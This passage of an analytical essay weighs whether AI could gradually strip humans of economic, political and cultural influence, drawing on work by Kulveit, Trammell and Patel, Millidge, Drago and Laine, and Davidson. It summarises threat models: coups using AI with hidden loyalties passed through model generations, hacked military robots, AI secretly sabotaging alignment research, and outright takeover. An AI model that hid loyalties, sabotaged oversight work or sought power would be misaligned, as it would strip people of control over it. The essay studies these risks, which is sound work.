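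None of these measures can show whether wages will hold steady or collapse. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise at first and then collapse. The number of remaining tasks that machines cannot do at any price would be more informative, but nobody has a good count.

### Living on assets instead of wages

People can lose their jobs and still have influence as customers. Many retired people do no paid work, yet firms compete to sell them holidays, cars and medicines. If AI took over all work, the money that now pays workers would go to the owners of firms, computers and power stations. Those owners are people, at least today, and firms would have strong reason to produce what they wanted. Production could therefore continue to serve human wishes even if labour's share of income fell to zero.

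In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agree that income would go to owners, and ask who the owners would be. They return to the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates without limit unless taxes or disasters interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker can use only so many hammers, so when the rich accumulate more of them, each hammer earns less and the workers who can use them earn more. If robots can use the hammers, this correction disappears and Piketty may turn out to be right.

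Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no shares.

The assets that poorer people do own may gain little from AI-driven growth. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots or electricity. The fastest growth may come from private companies that small investors cannot buy into. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

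Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to keep widening because rich people save more of their income and can get better returns. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up. These countries have grown quickly by importing machines and giving their workers better tools, but this would no longer help much if machines didn't need workers. Most people would then struggle to live on assets, even if humans owned everything.

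A tax on capital could spread the income more widely, and Trammell and Patel recommend one that is global and rises steeply with wealth. It would have to be global because investors can put their money in low-tax countries. If investments earn 5% a year and an investor puts all the proceeds into a low-tax country, that country will hold twice as much of the capital as the high-tax country after about a decade. If they earn 100%, it takes a year. Whether states would tax the owners and pay everyone else depends partly on what states would still need from their citizens.

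Replying to this forecast in *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz questions several of its assumptions, including that the world will be stable, that families will be able to pass on their wealth, and that the universe will continue to support humanity. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds it hard to keep track of everything involved, from how fast equipment wears out to who actually pays a tax.

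Even if Trammell and Patel are right, extreme inequality would not mean that humanity as a whole had lost its influence. A thousand families who owned and could direct every robot on Earth would have more control over the economy than any group in history, although nearly everyone else would have lost theirs.

### How people could grow richer and still lose most of the economy

A hypothetical example shows how a smaller share can go with much greater wealth. Suppose that people direct 90% of the world's wealth and AI systems direct the other 10%. Human-directed wealth grows by 15% a year after people have paid for everything they consume. The AI systems reinvest all their returns, and their wealth grows by 20% a year. If total wealth starts at 100 units, then after $t$ years

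$$\text{human-directed wealth} = 90 \times 1.15^t, \qquad \text{AI-directed wealth} = 10 \times 1.20^t$$

| Year | Human-directed wealth | AI-directed wealth | Human-directed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 50 | about 97,500 | about 91,000 | 52% |
| 100 | about 106 million | about 828 million | 11% |

After 50 years people are about 1,080 times richer and still direct slightly more than half of all wealth. AI-directed wealth overtakes theirs two years later. By year 100 people are more than a million times richer than at the start, but their share has fallen to 11%.

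The AI systems don't have to be better investors for this to happen. Both groups could earn 20% a year, but if people spent a quarter of their returns on food, holidays and other things they enjoy, their wealth would grow by only 15%. Over a century, a difference of a few percentage points has a large effect. If AI-directed wealth grew by 16% a year instead of 20%, people would still direct about 79% of all wealth after 100 years.

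*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar "dual" economy. As long as AI systems respect human property rights, people and AI systems accumulate capital in parallel, and the human share of the whole shrinks toward zero. The growth rates in the example are much too high to last a century on one planet, because land and energy would run short. If growth stopped after 50 years, people would still have about half of the whole.

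Now suppose that people own every share in the firms that the AI systems run. Nothing else changes, including what the firms build, but people now legally own all of the world's wealth in every year. If the shareholders voted for a 1% dividend in year 100, they would receive about 8.3 million units, or 83,000 times the world's total wealth at the start.

If the firms pay the dividend, and would also close a factory or change course when shareholders told them to, then people control the wealth and "AI-directed" was the wrong description. But the firms might delay the payment, issue new shares to each other, or persuade shareholders that any dividend would be a mistake. In that case, 89% of the economy is beyond human direction, even though people still legally own the firms. Which case is right cannot be determined from the growth rates, because it depends on whether legal ownership gives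 people control.

### Whether ownership would give people control

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that owning capital would not keep humans from losing influence over the economy. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, he compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. He points out that aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the political system just when industry began to need enormous investment, so they should have been able to buy the new economy. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or lost their importance altogether, in some countries without any violence.

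Millidge's explanation is that the landowners' wealth was in farmland, while the best returns came from factories, mines and railways that were hard for outsiders to understand. Even someone who owned a share of everything in 1780 would have missed most of the growth, because it came from firms that did not exist yet. A landlord who rented a field to a factory owner had little idea how much the factory would earn, so he could not set the rent high enough to capture all of the profit. Millidge expects AI systems to accumulate wealth of their own in a similar way, by keeping profits that humans fail to capture, even if the systems start with nothing.

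Millidge argues that the original owners would eventually lose most of the economy even if newcomers took only a very small share in each round of growth. If existing owners keep 99% of the economy in each round and newcomers get the rest, the original owners' share falls below half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners probably keep less than half of the new value in practice. If they kept exactly half each time, the original owners' share would fall below 1% after seven rounds.

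Readers disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this average counts only families that kept their titles and estates. Nobles made up perhaps 3 or 4 million of the 170 to 190 million people in 18th-century Europe, and very few of their descendants live on rent from land today. Neither side had figures for what happened to a typical noble family. The example therefore shows that owners can lose their dominance, but not how often they do.

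A more important weakness of the comparison for AI is that factory owners grew rich because they wanted money for themselves, while an AI manager that wanted only what its owner wanted would have no reason to keep any. One commenter imagines an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats had the complete loyalty of a share of industrialists and workers equal to their share of the capital. Those aristocrats would probably have kept their position. Millidge's argument therefore applies mainly to AI systems that have aims of their own or that nobody can fully supervise.

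His point about managers is harder to avoid. Small shareholders already have little say in how companies operate, because they own tiny parts of many firms and cannot follow what happens inside them. They would understand even less if AIs managed the firms. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect AI work to be too fast, too large and too complex for people to oversee closely.

However, retired shareholders usually receive dividends without understanding the companies that pay them. Ownership gives a right to income and a right to make decisions, and people can keep the income long after they stop making the decisions. The example of the retirees therefore supports the claim that people could stay rich much more than the claim that they would remain in charge. Millidge accepts that people could stay rich, and thinks almost everyone might live better than today's billionaires in some respects.

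An open conflict between owners and managers would show who was really in control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses companies that AI systems would run for human owners, and notes that an owner would not willingly let an AI spend company assets on the AI's own goals. Today an owner can sue or replace a manager who does this. Replacing an AI manager would be much harder if every candidate were a copy of the same system, or if nobody else understood the business.

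Property also helps people only if they can keep it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) show that, under plausible conditions, taxes could compensate those who lose from automation, even if machines came to dominate human labour. But they also speculate about a "Malthusian destiny" for humanity if machines become far more intelligent than people. Thomas Malthus argued that populations grow until most people have barely enough to survive. Software can multiply much faster than people, and UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports Korinek's concern that humans may compete with it for scarce resources.

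Owning farmland would protect a family from that competition only as long as it could enforce its title. The more valuable the land became, the more others would gain by taking it. In reply to the reader who thought the nobles had done well, another commenter listed French royalty, Native American chiefs and the Qing dynasty, who all owned a great deal until they lost it to conquest or revolution. Millidge assumes a peaceful transition, so owners' prospects are worse than he describes if they also have to defend their property by force.

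AI-run firms might still respect human property because they would need reliable property law to trade with each other. This hope is reasonable, since courts today protect many people who could not defend their homes themselves, but a group can also respect property among its own members while denying it to outsiders. American settlers bought and sold land under a detailed system of legal titles, on territory that they or their government had taken from Native Americans. The settlers' titles were secure because a state enforced them, and the Native Americans who had lost the land had no vote in that state.

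## Whether states would still need their citizens and answer to them

Dividends, land titles and taxes on robots all depend on a state to enforce them. If AI made most people's work worthless, people would need their government more at the same time as it needed them less.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their people partly because they depend on them. People pay taxes, fight, staff government offices and mostly obey the law without being forced. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people willing to work as police. On this view, rulers built schools and extended the vote largely because they wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries "because they've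 needed us".

This account of history is incomplete, because being needed has often brought people very little. Planters in the American South needed enslaved workers, and the tsars filled their armies with serfs who never got a vote. The Gulf states depend on foreign workers who have almost no political rights. People gained power from being needed mainly where they could withhold what the state wanted, for example by striking or refusing to pay taxes. Even so, a state has less to lose by oppressing people it doesn't need.

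### Votes and the power to refuse

The law gives citizens of a democracy formal power through votes, rights and offices. Citizens also have the power to refuse, which means they can stop something from working by not taking part. Workers use this power when they strike, and a police officer uses it by going home instead of firing on a crowd.

Formal power often depends on people's ability to refuse orders. If a president loses an election and orders the army to keep him in office, the result stands only if enough soldiers disobey.

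But formal power can outlast real influence by centuries. A British bill still needs royal assent to become law, but no monarch has withheld it since Queen Anne in 1708. Voters could end up in a similar position if AI took over the work of government. They would still elect politicians, but the politicians would rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

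### Taxes without taxpayers

Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that states invest in people because they get a return. A government that pays for schools and courts later collects more tax from the people who used them. If AI companies produced most of the wealth, the government could tax those companies instead, and educating people would add very little revenue.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other countries came to rely on AI companies to a similar degree, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

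Citizens would lose bargaining power if their government relied less on their taxes. In an invented example, a government collects £1,000 billion a year, £850 billion of it from people's work and spending. A strike that halved the revenue from work and spending for a month would cost the government about £35 billion. If work and spending brought in only £50 billion a year and AI companies paid the rest, the same strike would cost about £2 billion, and the government could wait for it to end.

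Strikers who owned shares in the AI companies would not have much more leverage. The tax would come from their property, but they could not withhold it by staying at home.

However, the government would still have to answer to whoever funded it. If five companies paid most of the taxes, it would have strong reason not to upset them. Drago and Laine also warn that a country taxing AI companies heavily to support its people might fall behind countries that did not.

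### Police and soldiers who cannot refuse

According to Kulveit and colleagues, security forces restrain governments in two ways. Soldiers might overthrow a government that does too much harm to the people they come from, or let someone else do so. They can also refuse particular orders.

Soldiers' refusal to follow orders has sometimes decided who governs. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup planned for Soviet special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, but the forces did not, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing in 1989, however, when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, the government removed him and sent other units, which killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Refusal works only if enough people refuse, and a ruler with automated weapons would need fewer people to obey.

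Drago and Laine compare this to the change from bronze to iron weapons, using an argument from *Anarchy as Architect* by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and inequality fell after it spread. Weapons that only a few companies or governments could build would be more like bronze, while cheap drones might be more like iron because rebels can buy them too.

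Governments could also use AI to predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. Duvenaud thinks they would have a new motive to do this. Most people today are too busy with work to block roads all day, but if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, he expects the state would collapse unless it restricted protest. Employers would also no longer need people to travel freely to work, so restrictions on movement would harm the economy less.

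Wiblin pointed out that people in this account are supposed to lose political power because nobody needs them, yet the government cracks down because they have become such effective activists. Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. But a crackdown is a deliberate seizure of power that people might see coming and resist, so this part of his account is less gradual than the name "gradual disempowerment" suggests.

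### Law without officials

The people who carry out laws can use their own judgment. A planning officer can overlook a harmless breach, a jury can acquit, and a civil servant can leak an illegal order to a newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues think this discretion keeps states tied to human values, and that AI could weaken it by drafting laws, interpreting them and deciding cases. The law might also become so complicated that people could not use it without AI. People could set up boards to oversee the AI systems, but the boards might need more AI to understand those systems.

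Governments also leave many of their legal powers unused because they don't have the staff. Suppose a country has a million taxpayers, and 300,000 of them have made a mistake that the law treats as an offence. Human inspectors can check only 10,000 returns a year, so they miss most offenders. An AI system could check every return. The government might then prosecute only the 3,000 offenders who had criticised it, and each prosecution would be legal.

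Kulveit and colleagues also expect automation to reduce petty corruption and improve public services, which is partly why they think people would accept it.

AI might replace taxpayers, security forces and officials at different times. A government with robot police but human taxpayers would still need a working economy. But if only a few essential jobs still needed people, those workers would hold most of the remaining power to refuse to cooperate. A ruler could then, for example, pay 10,000 power engineers extremely well and ignore everyone else.

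### What oil money did to democracy

Some governments already depend less on their people than others do. A rentier state, for example, is funded mainly by sources such as oil rather than by taxes on its citizens' work. Ross, in *Politics of the Resource Curse*, credits the term's modern meaning to Hossein Mahdavy, who used it in 1970 for states that receive large payments from abroad. Hazem Beblawi added in 1987 that the money goes directly to the state and that only a few people help to produce it.

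In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross published a study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. It may also leave a country with fewer of the educated, specialised workers who tend to demand a say in government. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, call the study a landmark and say that researchers have cited it almost 4,000 times.

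The correlation might be misleading, however. Bad government may cause a country to depend on oil, because nobody wants to build factories there. A long-standing feature of the country, such as its colonial history, might also explain both its reliance on oil and its politics.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to remove these sources of error. They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, so that its permanent features could not affect the result. They found no evidence that resource wealth made countries less democratic. They also examined 53 countries that relied on resources and concluded that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected.

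Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and argue that most of those two centuries reveal little about oil. Mexico became the first country to produce $100 worth of oil per person in a year in 1918. Only four countries did so in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets, mostly between 1973 and 1976, or forced better terms on them. Haber and Menaldo had therefore combined about 175 years in which governments usually did not get the oil money with about 30 in which they did.

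When Andersen and Ross analyzed the periods separately, they found that oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers.

These are simple comparisons, but the effect also appeared in Haber and Menaldo's own statistical model once it allowed for a change around 1980. It remained when Andersen and Ross moved the date of the change to any year from 1982 to 1990, and it was larger when they allowed several years, rather than one, for oil to affect politics.

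They also found that Haber and Menaldo had misread the histories of the 53 countries. Countries without oil had become more democratic much faster than these had, so the fact that many of the 53 had become more democratic did not show that oil did no harm. Haber and Menaldo's reasoning would also make a drug that slows recovery look harmless if most patients who took it eventually got better.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger case, because their explanation fits the timing and they found the effect in their opponents' data. But something else may have made the oil states less likely to become democracies. Many new democracies after 1980 were in Latin America and eastern Europe, where military governments and Soviet control were ending, while many of the largest oil producers were Gulf monarchies. Comparing each country with itself over time does not rule out influences that changed in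 one region but not in another.

### How much oil can reveal about AI

The oil studies are mostly about whether dictatorships become democracies, while warnings about AI are often that established democracies could stop answering to their people. Oil might help keep a dictator in power without being able to bring down a democracy. Drago and Laine cite a more directly relevant 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

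In other respects, the comparison with oil may understate what AI could do. Oil pays for soldiers and officials but can't replace them, so even the richest rentier state still needs people to obey orders. Oil also runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them, as Saudi Arabia has started to do. Drago and Laine expect that a government that could rely on AI would have much less reason to do so.

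Who gets the profits from AI also matters. Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to protect dictators only after governments took the profits from foreign companies. If AI companies kept most of their profits, governments would not become rentier states in the same way, and the companies might become more powerful than the governments.

Living conditions differ greatly even among states that depend on oil. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat ruled each country throughout those years. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's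 circle kept most of the money.

Eibl and Hertog think threats of revolt explain why some autocrats build welfare states. Oman's rulers, for example, had fought a long rebellion in the south. If Eibl and Hertog are right, Omanis got hospitals because they could endanger the government, even though it did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones, and they point out that a ruler who gives in can later go back to repression.

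### Norway and today's pensioners

Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries and has an oil fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this success to the stable democracy, honest officials and critical press that Norway already had when it discovered oil, which meant no ruler could simply keep the money.

In *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, Wiens (2013) uses a formal model to explain why it might matter whether limits on leaders' power come before or after dependence on resource money. Leaders who come to depend on this money before their power is limited have little incentive to create limits afterwards. Applied to AI, this suggests that democracies should make rules about AI wealth before they depend on it.

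However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and people still run its hospitals and serve in its army. Norway therefore cannot show whether good institutions would survive if the state no longer needed its people.

Pensioners look like a better test. Most do no paid work and few could fight, yet politicians compete for their votes and rarely dare to cut their pensions. Their formal power seems to protect them even though the state gets little from them.

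But even if pensioners can't bring the country to a halt, workers and soldiers can, and they have reasons to protect pensioners' votes. If a government cancelled elections so that it could stop paying pensions, workers would lose their own votes and future pensions, and soldiers would have to enforce the decision against their parents.

No democratic state has ever been able to do without its citizens entirely. Kuwait's government needs its citizens less than Norway's does, since oil provides most of its revenue and foreigners do most of the work in private companies. Kuwaiti citizens have received generous benefits and could elect a parliament with real power to question ministers. In May 2024, the emir suspended the parliament, as earlier emirs had done in 1976 and 1986, and most citizens kept their benefits. This shows how a government can take away people's formal power while they remain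 comfortable, but it can't show what would happen in Norway, because Kuwait was never a full democracy.

Norway's experience and Masi and Ricciuti's study support building strong institutions early, but they can't show that strong institutions would be enough, because every democracy that has survived sudden wealth so far has had citizens who could still refuse to cooperate.

### How a few people could take control

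"Humans lose influence" can mean that most people lose it to a few others, such as a thousand families who own every robot, or that everyone loses it to AI systems, so that even presidents and billionaires can't change what happens.

Drago and Laine mostly describe the first. They expect AI companies, governments and owners of land and energy to trade with each other while everyone else loses bargaining power, without anyone having to break the law or seize a building. In their best case, the result is a society like a richer and more unequal Norway, where people live well but can't change their position. In a worse one, the families that were rich when AI arrived become a permanent aristocracy. Whether such an elite would let other people die is a separate question.

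Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can keep a society from following its incentives for a long time, but they claim that incentives tend to prevail eventually. The record of oil states only partly supports this claim, since Norway and Equatorial Guinea faced similar incentives but have been governed very differently.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a much faster route. Coups need people, so a general who wants to overthrow the government has to persuade soldiers to join him, and in established democracies they usually won't. The paper assumes AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, surpassing the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It identifies three ways such AI could make a coup easier.

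First, AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. Suppose the army replaces many of its soldiers with robots during a military crisis. The robots' designers train them to obey both the law and the president, but never decide which comes first. If the president later orders them to close parliament, they might obey.

Second, the loyalty could be secret. The head of an AI company could replace its engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass it on, and eventually the army would buy robots that seemed to obey its generals but would follow the company's head when he chose. Researchers have already trained AI models to hide their aims, but Forethought says this deception was basic and easy to detect at the time.

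Third, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They might use it to hack into an army's robots or to design and build weapons in secret. They would not have to control the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions were enough for some past coups, as long as the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

AI could also help people seize power by more familiar methods. Armed forces and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Elected leaders have also removed the limits on their power one at a time, and AI could help them find legal loopholes, influence voters and replace officials who might object.

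Forethought offers no estimate of how likely these scenarios are, and each has an obvious obstacle. Rival companies might have AI that is nearly as good, auditors might find the hidden loyalty, and someone might notice a secret weapons factory. To strengthen such obstacles, the paper recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, that nobody be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup alone, and that AI systems refuse illegal orders. If that last rule worked, robots might refuse more reliably than the soldiers in Beijing did. But someone would have to decide what counted as illegal in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court might disagree.

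A coup by people could also lead to a takeover by AI. In the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI had aims of its own, the new dictator might soon lose power to it.

### Kings who became figureheads

In his interview, Duvenaud also describes how everyone could lose power, including the people nominally in charge. He expects competition between countries to constrain every party, rather than one party to seize control permanently. A country that kept humans in charge of important decisions would fall behind its rivals. Voters might repeatedly elect candidates who promised human oversight and be disappointed each time. Politicians would increasingly relay their AI advisers' recommendations, which would produce better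 results at first.

Whether people keep their influence depends on whose orders a government's AI systems follow. If the systems obeyed the president personally, the president would become a dictator, and one human would hold power. If they followed the law, and parliament could still change both the law and the systems, people would keep their influence. Everyone would lose it only if the systems served an institution that nobody could redirect any longer, for example if parliament had handed the railways over to AI and no one remembered how to run them.

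Duvenaud compares humanity's prospects to the history of European monarchy. Kings once claimed absolute power and owned enormous wealth, yet some of their descendants are now figureheads with very little freedom to act. He suggests that humans could likewise remain the nominal heads of a machine economy they do not understand.

However, kings were brought to this position partly by force. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for 11 years, but had to recall it in 1640 because he needed money for a war with the Scots. He then fought a civil war against Parliament, lost, and was beheaded in 1649. James II fled in 1688 when an invading army landed and many of his officers deserted. In France, revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793. Later kings who gave up their remaining powers peacefully knew what could happen to those who refused. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be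 machines seizing a few countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to a takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

The objection is right about the decisive defeats, but the British crown also lost a lot of power afterwards without another civil war. As late as 1834, William IV dismissed a government he disliked. Its replacement could not win a majority in Parliament and resigned within months, and no British monarch has dismissed a government since. The king still had the formal power to dismiss a government, but he could no longer find ministers who could govern without Parliament's support.

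Parliament wanted the power that kings lost, just as factory owners wanted the wealth that aristocrats missed out on. So this comparison, too, applies only if AI systems have aims of their own or some people gain from keeping voters out. Kings lost power because they depended on other people for money and soldiers. Voters in an automated state would depend on AI for both, so this part of the comparison supports Duvenaud's claim that power follows need.

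Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive argument that people would fail to keep even a small share of the machine economy's wealth. He also thinks the most likely future is partial gradual disempowerment, followed by an alignment failure or a much faster AI takeover. The English kings lost power in the opposite order, first losing a war and then gradually losing most of their remaining influence.

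## Whether culture, loyal AI or joint action could preserve human influence

People could lose economic power without losing political power, or the reverse. Such a loss would become general and permanent only if every other means of recovery also failed. People might hope that human values would restrain AI, that their own AI systems would protect them, or that they could act together in time.

### How ideas have depended on living people

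Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, values and customs as well as art and media. They compare ideas to species competing to spread. Some ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, as parasites do. But every idea has so far needed living people to pass it on, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them.

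The Shakers, a Christian sect that reached America in 1774, are a gentle example. They forbade sex, so they could grow only by recruiting or adopting. They had several thousand members in the mid-19th century and have almost none today. But the limit can be slow and weak. Nazi Germany, for example, started a war that killed tens of millions of people before other countries defeated it.

AI could remove this limit, because AI systems could argue for an idea, spread it and act on it. If the Shakers had owned machines that preached, farmed and built more machines, their teaching could have outlasted its last human believer. Kulveit and colleagues think an ideology hostile to humans could therefore do more harm than any before it. They also expect AI to produce new ideas faster than people can learn to resist the dangerous ones. Societies took years to become wary of spam and online radicalisation.

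An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now behave like Sydney after a few lines of instruction. But people did much of the spreading, so the case shows only that AI can help pass on a pattern of behavior.

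In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, accepts that AI would remove an old safeguard but expects human customers to provide another. If people still have most of the money, AI systems that produce culture will have to please them. If AI entertainment ruined some people's lives, others would see this and copy those who were doing well.

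Kulveit replies in the discussion that culture largely determines what customers want. He points to anonymous Twitter accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who live on what Twitter pays them for posts. He thinks they influence even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answers that Musk remains exceptionally productive and powerful, so these ideas have hardly disempowered him. He adds that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. Another participant doubts that human ownership would help much, because companies already compete to produce clickbait for profit.

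One reader compares the situation to the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because few writers were as witty. AI could make wit common, so even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, it might be as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose the message they liked better. This is a good reason to doubt that whoever produces the most content will win. But whoever runs people's news feeds decides which messages they can choose from.

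Davidson concedes that very anti-human cultures could develop if people had already lost their wealth and legal protection. The cultural argument therefore depends on what happens to the economy and the state.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

The state can regulate companies, voters can replace governments, and the public can shame both. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these checks would be enough to preserve human influence, because companies, governments and the public can also influence one another in harmful ways. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies have similar reasons to oppose regulation, and the richer they become, the more influence they can buy.

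But a loss that spreads does not have to become total. Suppose that people lose 10 points of economic influence, and that every point lost in the economy costs them $k$ points of political influence, and the reverse. The total economic loss is then

$$10\,(1 + k^2 + k^4 + \dots) = \frac{10}{1-k^2}$$

as long as $k$ is below 1. If $k$ is 0.5, the loss grows only from 10 points to about 13. If $k$ is 0.9, it grows to about 53, and if $k$ is 1 or more, it keeps growing until people have nothing left to lose. Kulveit and colleagues explain why $k$ might be above zero, but the step to a general loss requires it to be large, and nobody has measured it.

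Davidson asks why the economy, culture and the state, which broadly serve people now, would not keep each other doing so. One of the paper's co-authors replies that they could just as easily go wrong together. Kulveit and colleagues have one reason to expect them to go wrong together, which is that all three face the same pressure to replace people with AI. Companies do it to cut costs, states do it to keep up with rivals, and individuals turn to AI companions because they are patient and always available.

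Kulveit wrote about reactions to the argument in a 2025 essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. By "shell games" he means that people move the hard part of the problem from place to place, like a ball moved between cups. For example, an economist might assume that the government will share out the wealth, while a political scientist assumes that citizens will stay rich enough to control the government. By "flinches" he means that people follow the argument partway and then turn to something more comfortable. The essay is a useful warning against relying on an institution without checking whether it would still work. However, the fact that people avoid an argument doesn't show that it is right.

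### When citizens live on payments from the state

Suppose AI firms do nearly all the work in a country, and the government taxes them to pay every adult £20,000 a year. Nobody starves, and shops still have customers. But the government no longer relies on its citizens' taxes, and it controls the money they live on. It could delay payments in a region that voted against it, or suspend them for anyone who joined an illegal protest. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the economy now serves people only as long as the state continues to serve them.

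People could still vote the government out. Alaska invests some of its oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's highest court later upheld the veto. Many Alaskans were furious, and Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018. But most adults in Alaska also had wages or other income, and the governor did not control the election. People who depended entirely on the payment would risk more by opposing the government.

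Davidson suggests giving people capital instead. The government would tax AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. At a return of 4% a year, each adult would need £500,000 to receive £20,000 a year. To cut off someone's income, the government would then have to confiscate their property rather than just stop paying them, which would alarm other owners.

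The capital would still be safe only if the state protected it. Davidson points out that property already depends entirely on the state. A participant speaking on Kulveit's behalf replied that people who lose their savings today can usually work, but pensioners who lose their pensions might starve. Davidson's plan would probably make abuse less likely, but it would not reduce the harm if abuse occurred.

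Attempts to protect culture raise a similar problem. A government that decides which AI-made content is too manipulative to publish gains power over what voters know. Giving voters more direct control of the government instead also gives more control to anyone who can manipulate them.

Some of these proposals could still work. Giving the task of preserving human influence to an institution that can do it is an improvement, and a state with honest courts might manage it for a long time.

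### What people could ask a loyal AI to do

Suppose developers have solved alignment, so that anyone can use an AI that is wiser than any human, tells the truth and serves its user's interests. People would not have to understand the economy or the law themselves. A shareholder could have her AI watch the managers, and a voter could ask his AI whether a new law would weaken him. A president could ask whether her policies would eventually leave her powerless. If so, her AI could negotiate an agreement with her rivals' AIs to prevent this.

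Davidson therefore finds it hard to see how everyone could lose power. He thinks dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies, and that all of them would want to keep their positions. At worst, they could shelter in a bunker while AI delegates competed on their behalf, and later take control of whatever the delegates won.

He also denies that letting AI decide is bad in itself. Compared with such an AI, he suggests, a human leader might be like a ten-year-old making important decisions. He argues that deferring can help people get what they want, as when a patient who wants to recover follows a good doctor's advice.

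AI that was only partly aligned might not stay that way for long. Over the years that gradual disempowerment would take, people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a human. AI would become more loyal if these systems made progress, but if they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Davidson admits that AI systems could fall between these cases, neither seeking power nor caring enough to solve the problem.

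He concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. He guesses that everyone losing power to aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If a small group did stay in charge, most people would not belong to it and would still lose power.

Kulveit answers that much depends on what "aligned" means. He agrees that the problem goes away if aligned AI carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection, but he thinks it remains if aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of. He expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution rather than any person in it, which could leave its nominal leaders as figureheads, like Britain's kings.

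Davidson asks why the people in office would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. In a democracy, though, no single official should be able to change them. Parliament and the courts would have to do it together, and they would need to agree that something was wrong.

### What competition would leave unsolved

Loyal AI can give everyone good advice and still leave them all worse off. Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to keep people in charge of their armies and industries or hand control to faster AI systems. The invented scores in the table show how well each country does by its own standards, with country A's score first.

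| | B keeps people in charge | B hands over control |
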